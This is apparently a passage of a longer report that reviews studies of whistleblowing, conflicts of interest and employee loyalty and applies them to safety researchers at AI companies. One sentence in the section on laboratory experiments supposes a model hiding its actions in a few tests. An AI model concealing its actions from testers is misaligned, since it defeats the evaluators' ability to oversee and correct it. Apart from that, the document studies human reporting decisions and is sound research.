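If three researchers rate their commitment to the field at 3, 5 and 7 on a seven-point scale, and give the company the same scores, the correlation between the two commitments is 1. If the company then forbids all three to publish a flaw that other companies' models probably share, the researcher with two 3s may not mind much, but the one with two 7s has to let down either the field or the company, and she cares a great deal about both. A positive correlation may therefore mean that conflicts are worst for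 the employees whom both the field and the company value most.

### Accommodation and the price of publishing

Industrial scientists have long faced decisions of this kind. In *Scientists in Industry* (1962), the sociologist William Kornhauser argued that companies and scientists usually compromise. The company needs the scientists' independence as well as their labour, so it relaxes some of its rules, and they accept some of its aims. A common arrangement is a second promotion ladder, which lets a good chemist gain rank and pay without becoming a manager. Chang and Choi still recommended this arrangement in 2007.

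Accommodation works best when the two sides can compromise. A company can delay a paper for six months, or let a scientist spend one day a week on her own projects. A safety researcher who believes a model is too dangerous to release is harder to accommodate. A delay or a limited release might help, but if she thinks nobody should have the model at all, a second promotion ladder won't do much to resolve her objection.

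Scientists sometimes accept a lower salary in exchange for the freedom to publish. This trade is hard to measure because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, so a simple comparison of jobs can hide it. For example, Ana might be offered $100,000 by a company that lets her publish and $120,000 by one that doesn't, while Ben, a weaker candidate, is offered $70,000 with publishing and $85,000 without. Each would have to give up pay to publish. But if Ana takes the job with publishing and Ben takes the one without, someone who compares only the jobs they took will conclude that publishing jobs pay better. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) avoids this problem by comparing different offers to the same person.

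Stern's data came from postdoctoral biologists with several job offers. Offers with more scientific freedom came with lower pay, and this held when Stern left out academic jobs. The result depended heavily on comparing the offers each person received. In an earlier, 1999 version of the paper, Stern estimated that companies that let their scientists publish offered about 25 per cent less pay on average.

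Scientists vary widely around that average. For *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial jobs that differed only in publishing opportunities. Some wanted much more money to give up publishing, many cared little, and a few seemed to see publishing as a burden. More able scientists tended to want more money. The salaries were hypothetical, so Stern's real offers are better evidence of what people will sacrifice, but the survey covered many more people.

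An AI company that restricts publication could therefore fill its safety team with people who don't mind, and then truthfully say that few of them complain. It might lose some of the best candidates, though. The reason a person wants to publish also matters. Sauermann and Roach suggest that a scientist who wants recognition may accept patents or a higher salary instead, but these are poor substitutes for someone who wants other people to have the result. A safety researcher who wants rival companies to know about a flaw is in that position, because a bonus would not inform those companies.

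### Gaps in the survey evidence

Most of these surveys asked people about their roles and their reactions on one occasion, when a bad mood can lower every answer. This may explain why, in Jackson and Schuler's analysis, people with more ambiguous jobs rated their own performance clearly lower (−.37), while other people rated it only slightly lower (−.12). It is also uncertain whether role strain causes dissatisfaction or the reverse, although three studies that surveyed people twice supported the view that role strain comes first.

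Loyalties may change within months. In Chang and Choi's survey, researchers who had been at their company for three to six months rated their commitment to it at 5.39 out of 7 on average, while those who had been there for seven to 12 months rated it at 4.56. Average commitment to the profession was 4.83 in the first group and 5.38 in the second. Perhaps the job disappoints people after a few months and they turn back to their field. But the groups consisted of different people, only 24 in the first and 27 in the second. The opposite curves for the two commitments over the first 14 months were also weak, and came from an analysis that Chang and Choi added after seeing the data. A survey that followed the same newcomers through their first two years would be much more convincing.

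Commitment to the company was higher again, at 5.25, among people who had stayed more than three years. That may be because people grow attached to their employer, or because those who didn't had left. Such departures can make a company look better than it is. If 30 of 100 safety researchers are in severe conflict and 20 of them resign, 10 of the remaining 80 will be in severe conflict at the next year's survey. The share will have fallen from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent without any improvement at the company.

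Much of the research on dual commitment covers accountants and lawyers, who have licences and written professional codes. An accountant who refuses to approve false figures can cite rules that her employer has to respect, but a safety researcher who objects to a release has no such code. She may also have millions of dollars in unvested shares, whereas Stern's biologists were choosing between ordinary salaries. The positive correlation usually found between the two loyalties may therefore make them look easier to combine than they are at an AI company.

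## Experiments on loyalty, conflicts of interest and reporting wrongdoing

An experiment, unlike a survey, can put people in a situation where they have to let somebody down. Researchers can then change one feature of the situation at a time and watch what people do.

### An unethical request

Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange tested 149 students in Amsterdam for *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012). A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student to name a few fellow students. He then said he and a colleague had kept six people in Rome in complete isolation, unable to see or hear anything. All six had panicked, some had hallucinated, and the experimenters had continued even when two asked to stop. He said he wanted to repeat the experiment with students and needed an enthusiastic statement that would persuade the student's friends to take part, without mentioning the bad effects.

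The experimenter gave the student three minutes alone to think, then seven minutes in a room with a computer, a mailbox and some forms. Anyone who thought the isolation study was unethical could use a form to report it anonymously to the university's research committee. The isolation study was fictitious, but the students didn't know that. A separate group of 138 students read a description of the situation and predicted what they and others would do.

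| | Wrote the statement and did not report | Refused and did not report | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the 149 students did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| What the 138 predicted for themselves | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| What they predicted for an average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |

An AI company that asks its staff whether they would speak up about a dangerous model should therefore expect more of them to say yes than would actually do it. The students who complied had no job to protect and could have left at any time, so fear of losing something can't explain much of their compliance. But they knew that the committee was already reviewing the study, and some may have thought it didn't need to hear from them. A safety researcher who knows that a release board will see her results could think the same about the board.

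Nine of the 14 students who reported the study had also written the statement, so people can both obey and report. Most of those who refused did not report. They tended to lose interest in their surroundings after refusing, and some may not have thought about the reporting forms. Personality tests didn't distinguish the three groups, but two of the groups had only 14 and 21 people, too few to rule out modest differences.

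Obedience also depends heavily on the request. In an earlier experiment, *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), the experimenter told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to another person, and only 30 per cent obeyed to the end.

### Fairness and loyalty

The Amsterdam students had only just met the man they could report, whereas an employee who reports a colleague may feel that she is betraying a friend. Waytz, Dungan and Young proposed in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (2013) that people in this position weigh fairness, which requires treating everyone the same, against loyalty, which favours one's own group. They ran five studies with people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website.

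In the first, 83 people rated how likely they would be to report seven offences, which ranged from taking $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. The offender was a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a family member. People who valued fairness more relative to loyalty were more willing to report, but the correlation was modest (.28).

Waytz and colleagues then tested whether changing these values affects the decision. They asked 142 other people to write short essays on why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse, and then showed them the same offences. Average willingness to report was 4.98 out of 7 after the fairness essays and 4.47 after the loyalty essays, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. When they repeated the experiment with 151 people and presented the essay and the offences as unrelated studies, the difference fell to 0.36 standard deviations.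 A difference of that size means that the average person in the fairness group is more willing to report than about 64 per cent of the loyalty group, compared with 50 per cent if the essays had no effect.

The essays affected willingness to report mainly when the offender was somebody close. In the first of these two experiments, willingness to report a family member was 4.44 after a fairness essay and 3.56 after a loyalty essay. For a stranger, the figures were not clearly different, at 5.48 and 5.37. AI safety is a small field, so the person a researcher might report could well be a friend.

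Waytz and colleagues also asked 135 people to recall a time when they had reported somebody they knew, or had decided not to. Those who had reported rated fairness as a reason at 7.98 out of 10 and loyalty at 4.72. Those who had kept quiet rated fairness at 4.51 and loyalty at 7.55. These ratings are people's own explanations of their past conduct, and some who kept quiet out of fear may remember it as loyalty because that is more comfortable.

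The last experiment came closest to actual reporting. In it, 157 people wrote an essay on either fairness or loyalty among Mechanical Turk workers, then did a typing task and saw some sloppy work, supposedly by the previous participant. They then said whether the researchers should block that person from future studies and whether he had broken any rules. The fairness group averaged 4.36 out of 7 and the loyalty group 3.72, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations.

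Answering two questions about a stranger is a very mild form of whistleblowing. None of the experiments had a group that wrote about a neutral topic, so it is unclear whether the fairness essays encouraged reporting or the loyalty essays discouraged it. In a newspaper article, Waytz and colleagues cautioned that their results didn't mean a five-minute writing task would make government contractors leak secrets.

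Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. Using a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees, they compared those who had reported illegal or wasteful activity they saw with those who had seen it and kept quiet. Each extra point on a five-point scale of concern for other people raised the odds of reporting by 32 per cent, while each extra point on a four-point scale of loyalty cut them by 12 per cent. For somebody with an even chance of reporting, that chance would rise to 57 per cent or fall to 47 per cent.

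The loyalty result is the weaker of the two, becoming statistically borderline once Dungan and colleagues allowed for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was. Their loyalty scale also included worries about relationships with co-workers and about seeming disloyal, so it partly measured fear of colleagues' reactions. And the employees described their values after they had acted, so they may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had done. To address this last problem, Dungan and colleagues ran an online study of 150 workers, who answered the questions about values before they knew that whistleblowing would come up. Both results held, but the study measured only what people said they would do, which was a poor predictor of what people did in the Amsterdam study.

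Fear of reprisal predicted what the federal employees said they would do in future but not what they had done. Their values didn't predict whether they reported inside or outside the organisation either. Employees who thought their organisation was fair, or who said it had explained their rights and the reporting channels, were more likely to keep their report internal. An AI company that wants to hear about problems before the press does could act on this last finding fairly cheaply.

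Loyalty can also encourage reporting. Dungan and colleagues mention an experiment by Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman in which reminders of loyalty to a group made its members more willing to report unethical behaviour. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often choose between loyalties, and that how abstractly people think about the situation affects their decision. They suggest that organisations remind staff of the wider groups they belong to. A safety researcher might be loyal to her team, her company, her field or humanity, so company leaders who constantly talk about benefiting humanity may make her more willing to report them.

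### Honest people with an interest

A safety researcher can report a danger only if she recognises it, and her position may affect that judgement even if she doesn't intend to deceive anybody. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the others. All the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, so they had reason to be careful.

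In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues put 112 people into groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent to advise each. Everybody read the same information. The agents gave advice that both sides saw, then privately told the researchers what they really thought the company was worth. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued it at $14 million, and an agent whose private estimate came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3.

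The sellers' agents privately estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. Their averages were almost $8 million apart, even though the agents had a reason to be accurate and their clients would never see the estimates.

Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' pay. Some received a fixed $9, some received a smaller sum plus a payment that depended on the sale price, and the rest received the smaller sum plus up to $10 more if the client chose to give it. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private estimates. In a third experiment, every agent had a fixed fee and some spent a few minutes getting to know their client. The two sides disagreed again, by about $5 million, and meeting the client made no significant difference.

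The likely explanation is that a person who argues for a high price has to think of reasons why the company is valuable, and those reasons come to mind first when she later tries to be neutral. She can weigh them honestly and still misjudge the company's value, because she has forgotten or never looked for reasons why it is worth less. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may also have wanted to stay consistent with the advice they had just given.

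Knowing about the bias didn't help the agents much. They accepted that their role had influenced them, but the buyers' agents in the second experiment thought it had lowered their estimates by only $0.13 million on average, when those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third experiment, 57 per cent of agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 per cent were right.

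### Researchers who own shares

Suppose a safety researcher has spent six months explaining to customers and regulators why a new model's safeguards are adequate. Then a late test gives a strange result, and she has to say whether to delay the release. The agents' estimates suggest that she will lean towards releasing the model even if she owns no shares. If she does own shares, selling them would remove that source of bias but not the bias that comes from having defended the safeguards.

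Shares may still matter. The second experiment had 56 agents, divided between two sides and three pay schemes. With only about nine in each combination, a moderate effect of pay could easily have gone unnoticed. The agents also stood to gain only a few dollars from an afternoon's work, and no laboratory experiment has offered stakes on the scale of Anthropic's share awards.

These results also don't show that a shareholder's conclusions are wrong. Even the auditors who imagined working for the company rejected its accounts 71 per cent of the time. Researchers can also be biased towards finding danger. A researcher whose job is to find failures, and whose friends outside the company already think the model is dangerous, has had plenty of practice in arguing that the model is dangerous. She may sincerely overrate a danger, just as a colleague who owns shares may sincerely underrate it. When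 either of them says that her position doesn't affect her judgement, she probably believes it, but her saying so is little evidence that it's true.

Since the agents couldn't correct their own estimates, it seems better to change who makes the judgement, or when. A safety team could decide before a test which results would stop a release. It could also show the results to someone who hasn't worked on the model and doesn't know which company built it. Third-party evaluators help too, though perhaps less than people hope. The auditors were also outsiders, but they were more lenient when the company was their client. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its next model is in a similar position.

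### Rewards and public approval

Some governments pay people who report corporate crime. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, tested such rewards with 471 participants in California. Each small experimental firm had a manager and two employees, who first did team-building tasks. The manager could then break the law to double the firm's shared fund. Breaking the law cost each of six "members of the public" $1, and the employees received part of the proceeds.

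Each employee decided in advance whether to report the manager if the manager broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions, a reporter also received a $5 reward, for a net gain. In some sessions, members of the public could send the reporter a smiling or frowning face. Butler and colleagues also varied whether members of the public knew that the manager's crime cost them money. The last two columns give the share of employees willing to report.

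| Public knew about its losses | Public could send faces | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

The reward greatly increased reporting in three of the four situations. It failed when the public knew about its losses and had no way to respond, and Butler and colleagues could only guess why. Each percentage is based on 20 to 34 people, so this exception may not replicate. The researchers had thought the reward might weaken the effect of public approval, because people could see a paid whistleblower as a greedy snitch, but they found no sign of this.

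When the public didn't know about its losses, the prospect of disapproval seemed to discourage employees from reporting. The effect was about 15 percentage points, though neither of the two comparisons in the table is statistically clear on its own. This matters for AI because most people can't easily see how a flaw in an unreleased model might harm them. A safety researcher may expect little thanks from the public, but others in the safety community would understand the danger at once. Butler and colleagues' participants faced only one audience, so we can't learn from their experiment which of the two would matter more to her.

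Paying people to report their colleagues can make them less likely to do so. Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, ran a telephone experiment with 2,040 employees of Afghanistan's education ministry, who could confidentially name colleagues who had missed work. When the employees believed the ministry might punish the absentees, 15 per cent reported somebody when offered no reward and 10 per cent did so when offered money. When Fiorin guaranteed that the ministry would never see the reports, the reward raised reporting from 6 to 12 per cent.

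It seems some employees would report a colleague for the pupils' sake but found it repugnant to be paid for getting that colleague into trouble. In a separate survey, 58 per cent of respondents supported unpaid reporting, while 69 per cent had reservations about paid reporting. Where Fiorin's result and the California one disagree, I would give his more weight because his participants were reporting people they worked with every day. A reward might persuade an AI researcher to report the company's executives but discourage her from reporting a teammate.

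A charitable reward might avoid some of that discomfort. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that rewards with a social purpose made people more likely to report wrongdoing than no reward did, and were no less effective than cash. Either kind of reward would have to be very large to compensate a researcher for losing several million dollars in unvested shares.

### From the laboratory to an AI company

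No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI company staff would report a danger. The nearest recent one, from 2026, let 300 observers pay to flag an unethical instruction. Flagging cancelled the instructor's gain and benefited a charity. Observers flagged worse instructions more often, and it made no difference whether the instruction went to a person or an AI system. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has invited staff at six AI companies to take a survey about raising concerns and plans to publish a report, but a survey of intentions would have the weakness that the Amsterdam students exposed.

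The largest difference is probably that participants in these experiments knew what the wrongdoing was, such as a manager breaking the law or a teacher missing work. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* points out that many of the most serious risks from frontier AI are not yet illegal. A researcher who sees a model hide its actions in three tests out of a thousand may not know whether the behaviour is a serious danger or a harmless quirk. Among the federal employees, each extra point of doubt about the seriousness or proof of wrongdoing, on a four-point scale, cut the odds of reporting by 17 per cent. Laboratory experiments may therefore overstate how often AI staff would report.

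Safety researchers also have careers, colleagues and shares to lose, which should make reporting rarer still. But many of them took the job to find dangers, and they can spend weeks discussing a worrying result with people they trust, whereas the Amsterdam students had ten minutes alone. It is hard to say how these differences balance out, so the laboratory percentages are a poor guide to reporting rates at any company. The causes the experiments identified, such as closeness to the offender and having argued for one side, are more likely to carry over.

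Researchers could directly test whether working for a company affects how safety staff judge its models. They could give safety staff at several companies the same test results, tell a random half that the model was their own employer's and the other half that it was a rival's, and ask everyone whether they would delay the release. Recording how many unvested shares each person held would show whether the difference between the two groups' answers was larger among people with more shares. The test results would have to be fictional but plausible, since staff might recognise a real model from their own company.

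## Field records of who reports, to whom and at what cost

Lawsuits, company hotlines and staff surveys provide evidence about employees who saw real wrongdoing and had jobs to lose. Most of this evidence concerns fraud and everyday misconduct, and some of the datasets are very large. But lawsuits and hotlines leave out people who kept quiet, and lawsuits also leave out people whose manager fixed the problem.

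### Four decisions

Near and Miceli, in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), counted a disclosure as whistleblowing if it concerned "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control and went to someone who might be able to act. They included people whose job is to report problems, such as internal auditors. Many safety researchers are in a similar position. A duty to report doesn't always protect the person who reports. Near and Miceli mention a Defense Department auditor who said his employer transferred him against his will after he reported a contractor's prices for aircraft parts.

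They described whistleblowing as a series of four decisions, two by the observer and two by the organisation:

1. The observer notices something and judges whether it is wrong. She is more likely to think so if the evidence is clear and the activity conflicts with her own values or the organisation's stated ones.
2. She decides whether to report it, and to whom. It helps if the problem is serious, she knows where to complain, she could find another job and she thinks a complaint would work.
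3. The organisation decides whether to stop the activity.
4. It decides whether to punish her. Punishment is more likely if managers think the complaint is frivolous or can easily do without her.

An employee may then report again. If her manager does not answer, she may go to a regulator, and if her employer punishes her, she may also complain about that.

Near and Miceli thought the hope of changing something probably matters more than fear in decisions to report. They cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80 per cent put whether reporting would be effective among their two most important considerations, while about 40 per cent chose protection from retaliation. In a recent survey described in HRTech Cube's *TalentLMS Reveals Gaps in How Protected Employees Feel at Work*, 56 per cent gave the belief that reporting would make no difference as a main reason for silence,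 and 36 per cent gave fear of retaliation. If Near and Miceli are right, an AI company that never punished anybody for objecting might still hear few objections if it also never changed a release date.

Federal employees in Dungan and colleagues' study were less likely to report wrongdoing when they doubted the evidence. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) had found much the same using questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations.

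### Intentions and actions

Many researchers study whistleblowing by asking people what they would do. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people, to see whether the same factors predict the intention to report wrongdoing and actual reporting. Characteristics of the person, the situation and the wrongdoing were all more closely related to what people said they would do than to what they did.

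They also found that features of the situation might be the best predictors of retaliation. This suggests that a safety researcher wondering whether her company would punish her should look first at how it has treated others who complained. *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) reports little further progress in research on the link between intention and action.

Ethisphere's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture* reports that more than 85 per cent of employees say they would report misconduct, but fewer than half of those who see it do. The two figures describe different groups, since most people who answer the first question presumably haven't recently seen any misconduct, but the gap is in the same direction as the one between the Amsterdam students' predictions and their behaviour. Ethisphere, a compliance firm, names fear of retaliation as the main cause, contrary to the TalentLMS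 survey. Both companies sell services related to the problems they measure, so neither finding settles the question.

Senior people also keep quiet about misconduct. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 43 per cent of board members said they had chosen not to report a concern about it in the previous two years, compared with 19 per cent of employees. The difference may arise because board members learn about more misconduct, but a researcher who takes a concern to a director still can't assume that the director will take it further.

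### Who exposed large frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, investigated who first exposed large American corporate frauds between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, because lawyers file one almost automatically when bad news lowers a share price. To remove weak cases, they kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501 lawsuits. They then excluded cases that judges had dismissed, settlements below $3 million and misconduct by outsiders such as share underwriters, which left 230. Finally, they dropped 14 in which the company seemed to have had bad luck. The remaining 216 are only alleged frauds, since most companies settled without admitting anything.

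Their searches produced about 800 news articles per case, which they used to identify whoever had started the chain of events. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the Enron whistleblower.

Companies' own managers and boards exposed about 30 per cent of the frauds, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the other 152 frauds, employees exposed 17 per cent, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, 7 per cent. Employees' true share could be higher, because some may have secretly tipped off journalists.

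Employees often suffered for reporting. In 37 per cent of the employee cases, the whistleblower hid their identity. Only 17 were known by name, and 82 per cent of those said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. As Dyck and colleagues point out, people who expect the worst consequences are the least likely to come forward, so whistleblowers' experiences probably understate how much the people who stayed silent would have suffered for reporting.

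Money seems to have encouraged employees to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Health-care companies get much of their income from the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify for this reward. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care but only 14 per cent elsewhere. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for how heavily the government regulated each industry and how many layers of management its companies had. Weak lawsuits were no more common in health care, which is some evidence against the idea that rewards mainly attract false accusations.

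Without a scheme like this, inside information is hard to sell. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried betting against its shares, then stopped when he realised he was breaking insider-trading rules. He offered information to an investor, a newspaper, a lawyer and the government, and got one small consulting contract in return.

About 35 per cent of the named employees may have reported the fraud to avoid legal liability for it, and 29 per cent had sued for wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues couldn't tell whether those who sued had been fired for complaining or had complained because they were fired.

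### Complaints usually start inside

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied 5,138 whistleblower lawsuits filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012 in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (2021). They obtained court documents for 1,335 lawsuits by 1,666 employees. Of these employees, 897 (54 per cent) clearly described complaining inside the company before they went to the authorities. The true share is probably higher, because some of the others may not have mentioned an earlier complaint. A small study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers also found that nearly all the insiders had first tried to fix matters internally.

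It makes sense for employees to raise concerns internally first, since they may have misunderstood something, and a manager can correct an error without a court case or a scandal. Those who complained internally mostly went to their direct supervisor (38 per cent) or top management (34 per cent). Only 2 to 4 per cent used a hotline, even though companies set these up for whistleblowers. Perhaps companies resolve most hotline complaints before anybody sues. But when Eugene Soltes tested the hotlines of 250 companies, he found obstacles, such as wrong phone numbers or broken websites, at 20 per cent of them. An AI company shouldn't assume that a lack of hotline reports means there is nothing to report, particularly if it hasn't tested the hotline.

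Of the employees who reported internally first, 60 per cent said the company ignored the problem, 10 per cent said it tried to cover it up, and only 6 per cent said it opened an investigation. All of these employees went on to sue, so the figures don't show how companies usually respond to internal reports. Suppose 100 employees tell their managers about false bills, and 90 managers correct them. Of the other ten employees, five give up and five sue. All five who sue will describe a company that didn't listen, although nine in ten managers acted. The five who gave up won't appear in the lawsuits, and neither will anybody who never complained.

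### Why more reports can be a good sign

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) covers many complaints that never reach a court. NAVEX Global, which runs reporting systems for employers, gave Stubben and Welch limited data on nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. Of these reports, 54.9 per cent concerned personnel matters such as discrimination or harassment, 15.7 per cent concerned business integrity, including bribery and false records, and 8.1 per cent concerned workplace safety. Only 0.7 per cent concerned accounting, although the law that required these systems was mainly about accounting.

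A large number of reports could mean that a company has many problems, or that employees are willing to talk about problems and managers have a chance to solve them. Stubben and Welch tested this by looking at what happened afterwards, and found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), their summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the internal reporting system was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years, and 20.4 per cent less in settlements.

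The number of reports depends on both the number of problems and the share that people report. If employees report 15 of 20 problems at one company and eight of 40 at another, managers don't know about five problems at the first and 32 at the second. Someone who only counts hotline calls would think the second company had far fewer problems.

Internal reporting may not be the only reason for fewer lawsuits, since well-run companies may both encourage complaints and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Companies with weaker corporate governance used their systems less, which also fits that explanation. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, Stubben and Welch found no evidence in the earlier version that active internal systems led to more reports to regulators. An AI company that wants to keep safety concerns out of the newspapers therefore has little reason to discourage internal complaints. A company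 that publishes how many safety concerns its staff raised should also publish what it did about them, since a low number could mean either that its models are safe or that employees are afraid to report problems.

### The cost of reporting

Employees who sued under the False Claims Act often reported retaliation. According to Dey and colleagues, 37 per cent of those who had complained internally said the company fired them, 16 per cent described harassment, 10 per cent described threats and 6 per cent described demotion. Only about a fifth reported no retaliation. Dyck and colleagues found similar results among their 17 named employees, though the samples differ greatly in size. Both studies rely mostly on employees' accounts.

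Surveys reach people with smaller complaints who never go to court. According to Jaeger, 46 per cent of people who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, in both the 2020 and 2023 results of a global survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative. Respondents might count a cold reception at the next team meeting as retaliation, so the figure doesn't measure the chance of losing a job.

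The long-term effects looked milder. Dey and colleagues found online career profiles for 89 whistleblowers, who took about a year on average to find a new job. For 52 per cent, the new job was at least as good as the old one, and another 21 per cent became self-employed. For a larger group, they used public records to compare whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex, similar age and similar position. One, five and ten years later, the whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3 to 8.6 per cent lower (about $5,500 to $6,500). Dey and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the two groups in divorces or trouble with the law.

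Dey and colleagues estimated income from the median for the neighbourhood where each person lived, so a whistleblower who lost half her salary but kept her house would show no loss. Rank-and-file employees bore most of the costs, according to their summary in NYU's *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, while middle and senior managers seemed to lose little. These estimates don't cover the loss of unvested shares, so it would be risky to conclude from them that a well-paid AI researcher has little to fear.

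Retaliation complaints often end in a settlement. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts 4,773 complaints to the federal workplace-safety agency that ended well for the employee between 2018 and 2023. The agency found reasonable cause to believe the employer had retaliated in only 203 of them, and the rest were settled. The figures don't include the total number of complaints, so they don't give a success rate. Specialists also told GAO that legal fees and vague non-disclosure agreements discourage people from coming forward. One thought that exclusion from a whole field could be worse than retaliation in the present job.

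### What rewards change

Rulings by appeals courts in three parts of the United States increased what False Claims Act whistleblowers could expect to earn. Dey and colleagues compared the affected courts with the others before and after, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than Dyck and colleagues' comparison of industries. Whistleblowers filed 6.9 per cent more lawsuits in the affected courts. The government spent 36.5 per cent longer on the average investigation, and more cases ended in a settlement. If the extra money had mainly attracted hopeless claims, the government would probably have dropped them sooner.

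Dey and colleagues found no sign that rewards tempt employees to skip internal channels, which companies often worry about. The share of employees who complained internally first did not fall. The SEC's reward programme doesn't require internal complaints but encourages them, and they can increase the award, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

Dey and colleagues calculated that a whistleblower's expected reward was about $140,000, far more than the estimated loss of income in a single year. They multiplied an 18.5 per cent chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million, and assumed that the whistleblower would get 20 per cent of it. On these figures, more than 80 per cent of whistleblowers would get nothing. Those who did get money waited about four years on average.

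The SEC's awards can be much larger, but they are scarce and unpredictable. The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in the 2025 financial year, down from $255 million in 2024 and $600 million in 2023, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC annual report confirms decline in whistleblower award payments*. It received about 27,000 tips in 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. Awards usually follow tips from earlier years, so dividing 48 by 27,000 would not give a new whistleblower's chances.

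### Lawful conduct and uncertain harm

Some AI safety concerns would fit easily into these datasets. If a company told investors that a model had passed a test it had failed, an employee who reported this would be doing much the same as an accountant who reported false sales figures. But a safety researcher may also object to a release that breaks no law and follows the company's own policy.

Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing could cover a researcher who objects to the release of a risky model, since it includes immoral and illegitimate practices as well as illegal ones. But it excludes an employee who only suggests improvements to legitimate decisions she dislikes. The researcher and her manager may disagree about whether the release is legitimate. Her manager may have seen other test results and honestly think she is wrong. By Near and Miceli's reasoning, that disagreement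 would make the company less likely to stop the release and more likely to treat her complaint as frivolous.

In 2019 Yaël Eisenstat, Facebook's former head of election integrity, wrote a newspaper article alleging that the company let political operatives mislead voters through its advertising tools. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said the policies were meant to avoid censoring political speech. Eisenstat says her career stalled for years afterwards, according to HR Grapevine's *Whistleblowers blow whistle on consequences of whistleblowing* (2025). A court would find it harder to decide which of these views about political advertising was right than whether a company had sent the government a false bill.

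It is even harder to tell whether an objector is right when the harm is uncertain and lies in the future. Suppose a researcher correctly judges that a release has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the company goes ahead, there is a 98 per cent chance that nothing will happen and she will look like an alarmist. If it listens to her, nobody will see the disaster she may have prevented. Neither outcome would lead to a settlement of $3 million, so Dyck and colleagues' method would miss her warning.

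Existing reward schemes would offer her little either. The False Claims Act and the SEC pay whistleblowers up to 30 per cent of the money the government collects from wrongdoers. A warning that prevents a lawful but dangerous release produces no fine, so she would receive nothing. A government that wanted to reward such warnings would have to pay for the information directly, and would need experts to judge which warnings were good.

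She also has no equally clear place to go after her manager says no. More than 95 per cent of the employees who went outside first under the False Claims Act went to a court. A safety researcher with no violation to report might think first of a third-party evaluator or a friend at a non-profit. An evaluator that can question the company's executives may be able to act on what she tells it, as Near and Miceli's definition requires, while a friend with no influence over the company probably can't. The company could treat both conversations as the same breach of confidentiality.

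A safety researcher who speaks up might also have to change industry, as 35 per cent of whistleblowers did for their next job in Dey and colleagues' sample of online profiles. Only a few companies train frontier models, so she could quickly run out of similar employers if she lost their trust. But an evaluator or non-profit might want to hire her precisely because she had spoken up, an option that a hospital billing clerk who reports fraud doesn't usually have.

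## Drug-safety professionals inside pharmaceutical companies

When a drug company employee finds that a medicine is hurting people, she has a way to report it, because the law requires the company to pass the information to a government agency. But the company whose product she monitors also pays her salary, which puts her in much the same position as a safety researcher at an AI company.

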